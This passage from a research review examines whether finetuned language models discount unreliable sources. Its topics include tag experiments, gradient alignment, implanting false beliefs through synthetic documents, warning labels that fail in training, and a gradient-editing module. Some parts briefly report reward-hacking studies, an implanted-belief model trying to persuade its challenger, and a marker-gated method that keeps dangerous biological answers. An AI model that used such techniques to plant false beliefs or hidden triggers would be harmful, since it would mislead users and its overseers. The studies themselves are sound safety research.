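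Another variation trained the model on all the documents at once instead of in two stages, and the gap was about as large as before. This matters because pretraining doesn't present a source's record before its new claims either. But training on everything at once makes the result harder to interpret, because the model is learning how reliable each tag is while also using the tags to judge new claims.

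The researchers also compared learning through the weights with reading a definition in the prompt. In the prompt version, the definition came directly before each question in both finetuning and testing. The model learned to rely on definitions with the good tag and ignore those with the bad tag, even for aliases it had never seen. The bad tag's record therefore had a clearer effect when the definition was in the prompt than when the model had learned it through the weights. But finetuning had rewarded this model for ignoring the bad tag in exactly this situation, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot treats a dubious source in its prompt.

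### Two awkward results

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried definitions with a tag the model had never seen. Half of the tagged definitions in the first stage had been false, so an ideal reader would give a definition with a new tag about even odds of being true, and would trust the new tag more than the bad tag but less than the good one. But on one test, the model learned more from definitions with the new tag than from those with the good tag.

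This makes it hard to say that the model had come to trust the good tag. The first stage may have mainly taught it to make less use of the bad tag. That would explain why the good tag had no advantage over an unfamiliar tag, but not why it did worse. This is only a guess, but a tag may lose some of its effect after appearing in front of a thousand definitions.

The result is less damaging to the claim that models discount a discredited source. The natural test of that claim compares a source with a bad record to one with no record. The good tag still beat the bad tag, so on this test the new tag beat it too.

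The other awkward result comes from the experiments in which the tags were only partly reliable. Suppose the good tag is right about 95% of people and the bad tag is wrong about 95%. The question-answer pairs about the aliases then contradict the good tag's few false definitions and support the bad tag's few true ones. When the researchers asked who these aliases were, the model repeated the good tag's false definitions more often than the bad tag's true ones. The source's general record influenced its answers more than the evidence about the individual claim did.

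An ideal reader would do the opposite. If the good tag says that an alias is Cleopatra, and another document says that the person behind that alias was a man, the definition is wrong however good the tag's record. For the bad tag, the odds that a definition is true start at 1 to 19. If a wrong person would fit any one answer a third of the time, all five answers would fit a wrong person with probability 1/243. When all five do fit, the odds rise to 243 to 19, so the definition is about 93% likely to be true.

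The test somewhat favored the definitions, because a definition states the person's name, while the question-answer pairs only allow the model to work it out. Even so, the result suggests a risk in teaching models to rely on reputation. A model might retain a respected publisher's occasional errors even though other training documents refute them, and fail to learn a disreputable site's occasional true report. People, too, can let a source's reputation override evidence about what it says, but the evidence in this experiment was about as direct as it could be.

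### Choosing between claims and accepting an uncontested one

GPT-3 followed the more reliable outlet almost every time, whereas Pythia relied only slightly more on the good tag than on the bad one. GPT-3 is over sixty times larger, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also measure different things.

In the news experiment, two sources contradict each other and the model has to pick one, so even a slight preference for one source can settle every case. In the tag experiment, nothing contradicts the claim that pkuva is Marie Curie, so the model can accept it without rejecting anything else. This experiment tests whether the tag's record alone makes the model less likely to accept the claim.

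Both situations can arise with the health website. If a better publisher reports that the zinc spray doesn't prevent hay fever, the model has to choose between the two claims, and even a weak sense of which source is more reliable may be enough. If only the website has written about the spray, the model has to discount a claim that no other source disputes. This is harder, and probably common in practice, since reputable publishers don't bother to refute most of what a bad site says.

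*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as abduction, or inferring the hypothesis that best explains some observations. Here the hypothesis is that a certain source is reliable, and the observations are the documents that confirm what it says. This reasonably describes how a model could infer that TechNews is the better outlet, but it doesn't explain why the inference should change how much the model learns from a later document when no further observations depend on it.

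### Later experiments

In the closest follow-up, *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of each in two different styles, and finetuned Llama 2 on both. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions of each fact. If style made no difference, each style should win half of the comparisons.

The model favored newspaper style over the style of a novel in 64% of comparisons, newspaper style over social media in 61%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching styles. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. These figures are averages over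 five kinds of fact, and the individual results vary a lot. In the comparison with novels, the model favored newspapers 80% of the time on dates of birth but only 55% on employers, and the figure for dates of birth fell to 57% when the test sentences sounded like a novel.

Pretraining could already have biased a model toward some writing styles, so Li and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they attributed the biographies to invented newspapers, with phrases such as "According to Global News". For some people, the finetuning text included extra biographies without a source, most of which agreed with one group of newspapers. For the others, it contained only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. The design and result were similar to those of the experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews. When both groups had equal support, the model had no preference. As the support became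 more one-sided, the model more often favored the better-supported group's biographies of the people who had no extra ones. At a ratio of 9 to 1, this preference grew with repeated passes over the finetuning text and levelled off around the tenth.

In another version, all the biographies cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number showed which ones to believe. Biographies from volumes below 1,000 had more support than those from later volumes, or the reverse. The model still learned to prefer the better-supported group, even though it had to compare numbers to tell the two groups apart.

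The last experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to discrediting a source. Llama 2 initially preferred claims in newspaper style to claims in the style of novels. The preference disappeared after they finetuned it on text in which the unsourced biographies supported the two styles equally often, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. So a model that has learned to favor a kind of source in pretraining can learn to disfavor it from a fairly small amount of later evidence. But the experiment again tested only choices between conflicting claims, so it doesn't show whether the model would have doubted an uncontested claim in newspaper style.

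In all of these experiments, a source earns its reputation by agreeing with other documents, which is a good guide to the truth only if those documents are mostly right. If hundreds of blogs repeat that marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure and one medical journal denies it, the journal is the source that disagrees with the rest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent and therefore reliable. A human reader faces the same problem but may have other grounds for trusting the journal, such as knowing how it checks its articles.

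There is less evidence from realistic text, and it suggests that how credible a document looks has little effect. Slocum and colleagues had a model rewrite the documents they use to implant false claims, changing how credible the documents looked and as little else as possible. This didn't strongly affect how well the finetuned model learned the false claim. Consistency between the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered more.

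This result is consistent with the earlier findings. The documents varied in how credible they looked, but nothing in the finetuning text showed that credible-looking documents are more often right. They also all supported the same false claim, so the model never had to choose between them as it did between newspapers and novels. But the result does count against simply assuming that findings from random tags extend to the web. When many documents all support one claim, any small discount for dubious-looking sources may be too weak to notice.

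No one appears to have combined the two by replicating the tag experiment with realistic articles from named publishers, a record that other documents reveal, and new claims that nobody contests. Evans, in his 2026 reading list on out-of-context reasoning, still cites the work on implicit meta-learning as the reference for source reliability, and notes that the early papers studied weaker models. Larger models did better in most of the comparisons above, so a current model might discount a bad source more strongly than Pythia did. The small gap is a finding about models from 2023 and earlier and doesn't establish a limit on what finetuning can teach.

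### Going back over old claims

None of these experiments tests whether a model revises what it has already learned from a source. That would require teaching the model a source's claims, then showing that the source is unreliable, and then asking about the original claims again. No such experiment appears to have been published. The single-stage version of the tag experiment doesn't test this, because the model trains on every definition many times and so sees each one again after it has had plenty of evidence about the tags.

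Researchers can change a model's particular beliefs by contradicting them. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on text in which a set share of the statements about a fact, from 10% to 100%, assert a plausible falsehood. It measures how far the model's preference shifts from the true version to the false one, and finds that enough false statements can overwrite the fact. In the health website example, this would mean learning the six corrections, not revising the unchecked claim about the tea.

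*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that more training of the usual kind would produce the wider revision. Model editing tries to change a chosen fact in a trained model's weights without disturbing unrelated ones. The paper notes that the standard methods amount to a small amount of additional training on next-token prediction, which seems to have little to do with revising beliefs rationally. Some setting of the weights may make the model accept the new fact and adjust everything that depends on it, but nobody knows whether so little training of this kind can reach it. The paper does suggest that meta-learning effects might offer a way to build on mechanisms the model has already learned.

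Researchers could easily run the missing experiment with the existing materials by reversing the order of the two stages, as Dautriche and colleagues did with toddlers. The researchers would first train the model on definitions from two new tags, with no other information about the aliases, and check that it had learned equally well from both. They would then train it on definitions and question-answer pairs for *other* aliases, which would show that one tag was accurate and the other was not. Finally, they would repeat the questions about the original aliases. Models tend to forget some earlier material during further training, so only a larger fall in accuracy for the discredited tag than for the other would be evidence that the model had discounted it.

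There is some reason to expect a weak result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. With the usual wording of the definitions, the probes failed to identify which tag had introduced the alias. If the model no longer represents where a claim came from when it uses the claim, evidence against the source has no obvious way to change that use. The probes succeeded when the definitions put the alias before the tag, so whether a model can reassess old claims may depend on something as minor as where a document names its source.

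## Why training might make a model learn more from one source than another

Pythia learned more from definitions with the good tag even in the second stage of finetuning, when doing so no longer helped it predict any training document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no conclusive explanation for this, but they suggest that the tags may change how the model learns a definition, whether it uses the definition when answering, or what it takes the definition to mean. Joshi and colleagues propose more broadly that a model trained on human writing learns to tell truthful writers from untruthful ones.

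### Gradient alignment

For each training document, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how steeply the penalty on that document rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, which makes the document more predictable to the model. The step also makes other documents more or less predictable, depending on how closely their gradients point in the same direction as this document's.

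Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two gradients match. It is calculated by multiplying the gradients entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model with only two weights is about to learn two aliases, one defined with the good tag and one with the bad tag. Each alias has a question whose answer fits its definition. The gradient on each question is (2, 0), while the gradient on the definition is (3, 4) for the good tag and (0, 5) for the bad tag. Both definition gradients have length 5, but their cosine similarity to the question gradient is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6 for the good tag and 0 for the bad tag. With a step size of 0.01, training on either definition lowers the penalty on that definition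 by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so the model learns the wording of both equally well. But training on the good tag's definition also lowers the penalty on its question by about 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, while training on the bad tag's definition doesn't lower the penalty on its question. Pythia showed the same pattern.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the average similarity

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*k*) Σⱼ cos(∇*D*ᵢ, ∇*Q*ᵢⱼ),

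where *D*ᵢ is the definition of the *i*-th of *n* aliases, *Q*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th of its *k* questions with their answers, and ∇ stands for the gradient over all the model's weights. They computed it for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The average was already higher for the good tag.

This shows when the difference arises but does not explain it. As the example illustrates, how much a small training step on a definition helps with a question depends largely on how well their gradients align. A model about to learn more from the good tag should therefore show better alignment for it, whatever the cause.

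One possible cause is training in small batches. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of documents instead of the gradient over all of them. According to a 2021 analysis by Smith and others, this favors weights at which different batches have similar gradients. The effect is weaker with large batches. In the first stage, it would make the gradients of definitions and questions more similar. That does little harm for the good tag, whose definitions agree with the answers, but more for the bad tag, whose definitions contradict them.

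If this explanation is right, the gap between the tags should shrink as batches grow. It did, and effectively disappeared when a batch contained nearly all the documents. But the model's performance also fell on every kind of question, so the gap may have closed because the model had learned less. In a smaller Pythia model, the trend may reverse at the smallest batch size.

The theory, however, concerns the variance of gradients, which depends on the squared distances between them. By that measure, the gradients of the good tag's new definitions were no closer to those of their questions than the bad tag's were, and possibly farther away, probably because the good tag's gradients were longer. In the example, doubling the good tag's gradient to (6, 8) leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6 but raises the squared distance from 17 to 80, well above the bad tag's 29. For the first-stage documents,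 on which the pressure would have acted, the good tag was better aligned by every measure. The evidence therefore supports a role for gradient alignment, but it doesn't establish that small batches produce it.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model toward this kind of state. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a model so that finetuning it on a sentence, such as one about where Bob works, changes its answers as reading the sentence in the prompt would. Ordinary training moved Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model somewhat closer to this state for one tag.

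Li and colleagues also found evidence that some differences between sources arise during learning. When they finetuned Llama 2 on biographies in a single style, with no conflicting versions, it learned the facts faster and more accurately from newspaper and scientific styles than from the less formal ones. The model may have come to learn more from text that looks reliable, or formal prose may just state facts more plainly.

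### Selective retrieval

Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition but use only one when it answers. In the first stage, it would store them slightly differently because their tags differ, and learn to retrieve those with the good tag because they help it answer questions. In the second stage, it would store new definitions near old ones with the same tag, and continue to ignore those with the bad tag.

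If the model works this way, its internal activity while it answers a question about an alias might show which tag introduced that alias. But with the usual wording (tag, alias, name), the probes failed to detect the tag or even whether the alias had a definition, although they succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. The model learned more from the good tag with both wordings, so the effect doesn't seem to require retrieving the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude in their summary of the work that the hypothesis is "wrong / incomplete as stated". However, a failed probe is only some evidence that information is missing, and these probes were linear, so they could only check weighted sums of the model's activity.

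In a revised version of this explanation, the model always retrieves from where the good tag's definitions are stored and gets noise for any other alias, without having to identify the alias's tag. This is plausible, but one would still expect the probes to distinguish noise from a stored definition, and the probes didn't.

The order of the name and alias in the definitions also mattered. The test questions contained only the alias, such as "abfno", so the model had to learn to get from the alias to the name, such as "Cleopatra". When the definitions put the name first, the model did very poorly on questions about the name and showed no advantage for the good tag. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

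When the order was alias, name, tag, the good tag still had an advantage on ordinary questions, though a weaker one. This is odd because the model processes text from left to right, so it predicts the name before it reaches the tag. Perhaps the advantage came from learning to predict the tag itself. Li and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations grouped together newspapers with similar records after training on biographies that began with the newspaper's name, but not when the name came at the end.

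Models can retain some trace of the circumstances in which they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, finetuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about aliases, one after another. Probes could distinguish aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, probe accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra finetuning, the model itself could report, with about 80% accuracy, when it had learned about an alias. These traces record time, not source, but they make it less likely that the tag probes failed because models never keep information about how they learned something. Timing affects every document about an alias, whereas the tag appears only in its definition, which may explain why timing leaves the clearer trace.

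### A tag that comes to mean "false"

The result may seem unsurprising if the first stage teaches the model that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". The second stage then in effect tells the model that wqsei is Darwin and pkuva isn't Curie, so it answers as if wqsei were Darwin but not as if pkuva were Curie.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by skipping the first stage and finetuning a model on definitions with the words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model had already learned the meaning of these words in pretraining. When asked for the person's name, it did better on aliases defined with "is". But it did no better on those aliases when asked about the person, such as which country they lived in. The random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question. A learned meaning therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the full effect, unless the first stage teaches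 the model to apply the meaning more thoroughly than pretraining does.

Their more basic objection is that a model can understand "is not" when it reads a prompt without learning less from sentences that contain it. Nothing in either stage rewarded the model for letting the tag's meaning affect how its weights were updated. They regard the idea as an "insightful interpretation" of the result, but not an explanation, because no one could have used it to predict the result.

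### Groups of truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi and colleagues ask how a model could learn a general concept of truth when no writer is right about everything. They propose that writers who tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so the model can represent these writers as a group, which they call a truthful persona. Given some text, the model infers which group the writer belongs to and continues the text as that group would.

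The first test of this used Alpaca, a chatbot finetuned to follow instructions, and questions from *TruthfulQA*. A probe given only Alpaca's activity while it processed a question could predict better than guessing whether the model's answer would be true. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Alpaca may have been inferring what sort of person would ask the question, but the probe may also have detected loaded wording or a false assumption in it.

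In another test, they finetuned Alpaca on true answers to some *TruthfulQA* questions and tested it on 164 factually unrelated ones. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%, while finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. But "no" is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA*, so the model may have learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, finetuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, although finetuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

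Joshi and colleagues' most relevant experiment for source reputation used arithmetic. They invented four operators, each with a true and a false meaning, so that applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). They trained a small model from scratch on equations, each labelled with the speaker who wrote it. Some speakers appeared with all four operators and others with only three. The model then had to predict what speakers in the second group would write for the operator they had not used.

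In one version of the training data, two of the speakers who used all four operators usually got all of them right, and a third usually got all of them wrong. The model trained on this version predicted that a speaker who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth, and that one who had been wrong about three would be wrong about the fourth. In the other version, each of the three speakers was right about a different pair of operators, with little overlap, and the model did not generalise clearly. It even predicted false answers from a speaker who had been right about all three other operators, because the most similar speaker in its training data was wrong about the fourth.

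The model's internal activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker's text it was continuing. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. This resembles selective retrieval, except that the selection depends on the kind of speaker.

The experiment gave the model each speaker's identity, which a model reading the web often has to infer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed both names and stylistic clues. Each of their training texts contained two statements, either both true or both random. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can predict the second statement better. If a fraction *ρ* of the texts is true and there are many possible random statements, the saving is

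*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits.

Knowing whether a text is true provides a full bit of information when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model eventually learned the distinction. It memorised the true facts within about 1,000 batches and at first expected them even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, a simple probe could separate true texts from false ones, and at about the same time the model became less confident of the true fact when the first statement was false.

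Llama 3, a model trained on ordinary text, also became less accurate after false statements. Two false sentences lowered the probability of the right answer to a factual question by a factor of about 4.5, compared with two true ones. An unreliable writer's errors can therefore affect predictions even when no name or style identifies the writer. But this is an effect of text in the prompt, and it makes the model predict more falsehoods instead of correcting for them.

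Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for clusters of false statements in 2,913 news articles. Two events mentioned in the same article were both labelled as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, such labels normally record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so they are weak evidence of whether inaccurate articles contain several errors.

Recognising untruthful writers may help a model reproduce their errors more faithfully. Krestnikov trained models on problems that appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed a rule that the models could learn, the right answer's share of the probability was about 7 points below an even split. Without such a rule, it was about 5 points above. Even with such a rule, the right answer was more probable than the wrong answer that the rule selected. A source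 with a predictable bias may therefore be harder to filter out in training than one that makes haphazard mistakes.

The persona account doesn't fully explain the tag experiment either. It explains how a model could recognise an unreliable source and predict what that source will write, but not why the model would learn less from the source's next claim. The model might store the claim as something such writers say, separately from what it treats as true.

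In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on conflicting biographies of invented people and compared them with versions trained on only one biography per person. Both versions became more certain of an answer through their layers, but in the last few layers the models trained on conflicting biographies became uncertain again. Different parts of the model seemed to carry the conflicting facts, and the stronger signal determined the answer. By amplifying the parts that favored the other answer, the researchers could reverse 84% to 99% of the models' answers about the invented people, but only 48% to 78% of those about real-world disputes.

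They found no mechanism that settled conflicts in general, though their search was fairly coarse and they didn't vary the reliability of the sources. If there is no such mechanism, no single component could apply a source's reputation later, so reputation may have to affect how strongly the model learns each claim, as gradient alignment suggests.

### Discounting across unrelated subjects

Only the persona account directly predicts that a model would discount a source on subjects unrelated to its known errors. If the model has learned that some writers are unreliable in general, an error about herbs is evidence that the writer is one of them, which makes the writer's other claims doubtful too. A tag that had come to mean "false" would also apply to any subject, but the model might instead learn only "not this person". Gradient alignment and selective retrieval are compatible with a discount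 on unrelated subjects or with none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because in each one the new definitions were of the same kind as the old ones.

Finetuning can have effects this broad. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that it often amounts to adding the same vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity on every input, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards truthful writing would explain why Alpaca improved on unrelated questions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes an extension of the persona idea, the Persona Selection Model, in which training a chatbot selects and refines one of the many characters it learned in pretraining. But making a model more truthful in general is different from making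 it distrust one particular source.

Models also seem to represent truth in both general and subject-specific ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or logic, usually worked on others, though they failed on some kinds of lying. But when the researchers altered the model's activity directly, changing the subject-specific signals affected its behaviour more than changing the general ones. A model that learns to discount a source on one subject might therefore discount it on others too, but less strongly.

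The arithmetic experiment suggests that how widely a model distrusts a discredited source depends on the training text. A model would have reason to doubt the health website's train times only if, in that text, writers who are wrong about medicine also tend to be wrong about other things.

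## Finetuning on documents labelled as false or untrustworthy

A developer who already knows that the health website is unreliable could put a warning at the top of each of its articles before training a model on them, rather than relying on the model to infer this from other documents. Such a warning would be enough for a human reader, but in the experiments that tried this, models mostly came to believe the claims anyway, at least when the claims were plausible.

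The sources in these experiments have no track record. The warning is the only sign that a document is unreliable.

### Implanting a false belief

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning, which safety researchers use to study how a model behaves when it believes something false, for example that nobody is testing it. Slocum and colleagues begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model then comes up with documents that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and writes and revises them. The researchers then finetune Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For plausible claims, 10,000 synthetic documents were usually enough.

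They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four categories:

- egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- false versions of later events, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025.

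Slocum and colleagues judged how deeply a model held a belief by asking indirect questions, challenging the model, and probing its internal activity. For comparison, they tried to persuade the model with a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Both the prompted and the finetuned models used most of the claims in their work, except the egregious ones. When challenged, the prompted model often gave up its claim, whereas the finetuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. More reasoning made little difference. A finetuned Qwen model given up to 1,200 tokens to think critically about a question changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

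The evidence from inside the models is more mixed. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between them. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events before the model's training data ended and all of those about later events. The probes may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents, so a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims.

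Implanted beliefs may also have less influence than these tests suggest. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a training program scores answers) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they did not prevent this.

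### Warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues then added signs of falsehood to the training documents. They removed these signs when they tested the model.

| Sign of falsehood | Where it appeared | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A notice that the document is fake and comes from "Makebelievistan" | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
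| A longer notice identifying which parts are false | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A short notice of falsehood | Start of the user's message or of the chatbot's reply | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A summary of the false story, with an instruction to pretend it is true | Top of each document | Gone for egregious claims, weaker for others on some tests |
| The false story, with an instruction to pretend it is true | System prompt of each training chat | Gone for all claims |

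When the researchers showed the model a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false, but it didn't discount what it learned from such documents. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously artificial, yet finetuning on them still changed its beliefs. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning made no difference either.

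An ideal reader would learn nothing about Roman concrete from a document marked as false, but finetuning on such documents changed the model's beliefs substantially. The results for the most recent events are weaker evidence, because the original model already rated many of those falsehoods as plausible. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so it was often safer to guess that the event had not happened.

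The warnings may have worked only for egregious claims because such claims are hard to implant in the first place. If a claim about gravity contradicts everything else the model has learned, a small additional doubt may be enough to keep the model from adopting it. With a plausible claim, 40,000 documents support it and almost nothing else the model has learned contradicts it. A warning could still have a slight effect there without changing the model's answers.

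The instruction to pretend worked much better than the warnings, though it prevented belief completely only in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned something like a role from the training, which left what it says in its own voice unchanged. Another possibility is that the instruction left the model less to learn. A chatbot told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F will already give that answer, whereas one told only that the claim is false would normally give a different one. Training on the answer therefore changes the first chatbot's weights less.

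*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similar effect for behaviour. Finetuning sometimes teaches a model an unwanted trait along with a useful skill. If the training data includes a system prompt that calls for the trait, the model is less likely to show it later without the prompt.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the same failure in Qwen3-8B and developed a workaround. Mayne and colleagues had named the failure "negation neglect" earlier that year. Their best-known example is the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics.

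After finetuning on documents that began and ended with strongly worded notices that the content was fictional, the model treated the claims as fictional in only about 9% of its answers. Penman then left out the notices and instead used a separately trained module, called Goggles, to edit the gradients during finetuning. The figure rose to about 91%.

Penman doesn't change the main weights of the model. The training program adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, at each of many points in the network. With the module switched on, a training step works as follows:

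1. The model predicts the tokens of a document, and the program computes the ordinary gradient *g* for the adapter.
2. For every token, the module receives the signal entering the adapter, the gradient arriving at the adapter's output, and the adapter's current contribution.
3. Small networks in the module turn these into a correction for each token, and the module averages the corrections over the document to get *r*.
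4. The program updates the adapter using *g* + *r* instead of *g*.

After training, Penman removes the module and keeps the adapter. The model then answers questions without a label or special prompt.

The module has to learn which corrections to make. Penman assembled about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 subjects, with about ten questions on each subject. Some documents made false claims about real things and others described things that don't exist. For each subject, a copy of the original model acted as teacher. Its prompt contained the claim and a note that the claim was fictional, and it answered the questions as if from memory, mentioning that the content was fictional. A student copy without the note trained on the documents through the module, usually for many steps, and Penman compared its answers with the teacher's.

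The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *s* log(*s*/*t*),

where *s* and *t* are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. The divergence is zero if they agree. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" 0.9 when asked whether Sheeran won. A student with the opposite probabilities has a divergence of 1.76, and a student that gives "yes" 0.2 has one of only 0.04. Penman adjusted the module to reduce this divergence, working backwards through short stretches of the student's training to find how each correction had affected the answers. A second term of equal weight penalised changes in the student's answers to unrelated questions. Without it, the module might have taught the student to call everything fictional.

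Penman tested the finished module on subjects it had not encountered. Two tests used about 10,000 documents each, one set about Sheeran and one about an invented dentist in Portland. The others used short finetuning runs on 24 invented novelists and 50 assorted invented things. The table shows how often the model treated the content as false. A model that gave opening hours for the dentist's practice failed, even if it never asserted that the dentist was real.

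| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Assorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Plain documents, fiction module | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Plain documents, Redwood module | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Plain documents, teacher present | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

In the first two rows, the labels had no overall effect. The fiction module's four scores average 88%, slightly below the headline figure of 91%, but the contrast with the labels is just as clear.

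In the last row, the student learned from the documents and the informed teacher's answers at the same time, and it did at least as well as with the fiction module. The module is more convenient, though, because once trained it can be used on any document, while the teacher method needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject.

The Redwood module taught the model to attribute the content to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead of just calling it fictional. The resulting model nearly always cited this origin when asked whether the content was real, and never did so when asked neutral questions. This is a form of source memory, which models usually lack. But the module teaches the same origin for every document, so it wouldn't help a model remember which of several websites made a claim. *DebugLM* (2026) aims for finer detail by training a model to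 link what it learns to tags for particular sets of training data.

Penman reports that the effect persists under further training that pushes the model back towards the claim. The effect did last through all 656 steps of the two longer runs, but the module was editing the gradients from the planted documents throughout. A stronger test would remove the module and continue training on the same documents, to show whether the effect lasts without constant correction.

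Side effects were small. Scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error, and the fiction module barely affected the model's knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects. But the largest effect of each adapter grew to about twelve times its normal size, nearly all of it in a single direction. Capping this growth caused no visible harm.

Only one author has tried the method, on one base model. Each combination of model, adapter design and message needs its own module, which takes about 12 hours to train on 16 high-end chips. The message also doesn't take effect if the later finetuning uses smaller steps than the module was trained with. The error margins cover different orderings of the documents but not retraining the module. In the two short tests, Qwen3-8B itself judged the answers.

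A more basic limit for source reputation is that someone has to decide which documents should pass through the module. The module could make a model discount the health website's articles once the developer knows that the site is unreliable, but it can't detect that the site is unreliable.

### Why a label can work in a prompt and fail in training

When a model answers a question, it can read labels in its prompt but not those in its training documents. It will doubt a claim that was labelled false or untrustworthy in training only if training changed how it stores or uses that claim, and the training objective does little to encourage such a change.

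Suppose the health website's article about marrowleaf tea carries a warning at the top. The model can predict the article equally well whether it learns that the tea lowers blood pressure or only that articles with this warning say it does. The tea never appears in the training text without the warning, so nothing penalises the model for learning the simpler, unconditional claim.

Penman suggests that length may matter, since a label has far fewer tokens than the document it describes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longer notice worked no better than a single sentence. How much a label helps with prediction may matter more. After the first few lines of the article, the warning hardly helps the model predict the rest, which would be much the same if the author were sincere.

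According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn to respect the labels, but that this state is unstable and further finetuning moves the model away from it. This fits the idea that the training objective doesn't reward respecting the labels.

Models don't always handle falsehood well in prompts either. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers were the same as without the "not". Understanding a clear warning above a document is probably easier than answering such an odd question, but the result is a reason not to assume that models fail only in training.

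If this explanation is right, a marker should work better when the training text also shows how to respond without it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model in this way on dangerous biological questions. Each question appears twice, once with a special marker before the dangerous answer and once with a refusal and no marker, so the model has to use the marker to predict which answer comes next. According to the paper, the model gives the dangerous answers when the marker is present and refuses when it is absent.

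*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes the more direct remedy of finetuning a model on false claims paired with corrections from fact-checkers. The text the model learns to predict then includes a rejection of the claim, instead of asserting the claim below a warning. This should help with the six exposed claims on the health website, but it offers no correction for the claim about the tea, which nobody has checked.

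### Do the labels contradict the tag experiments?

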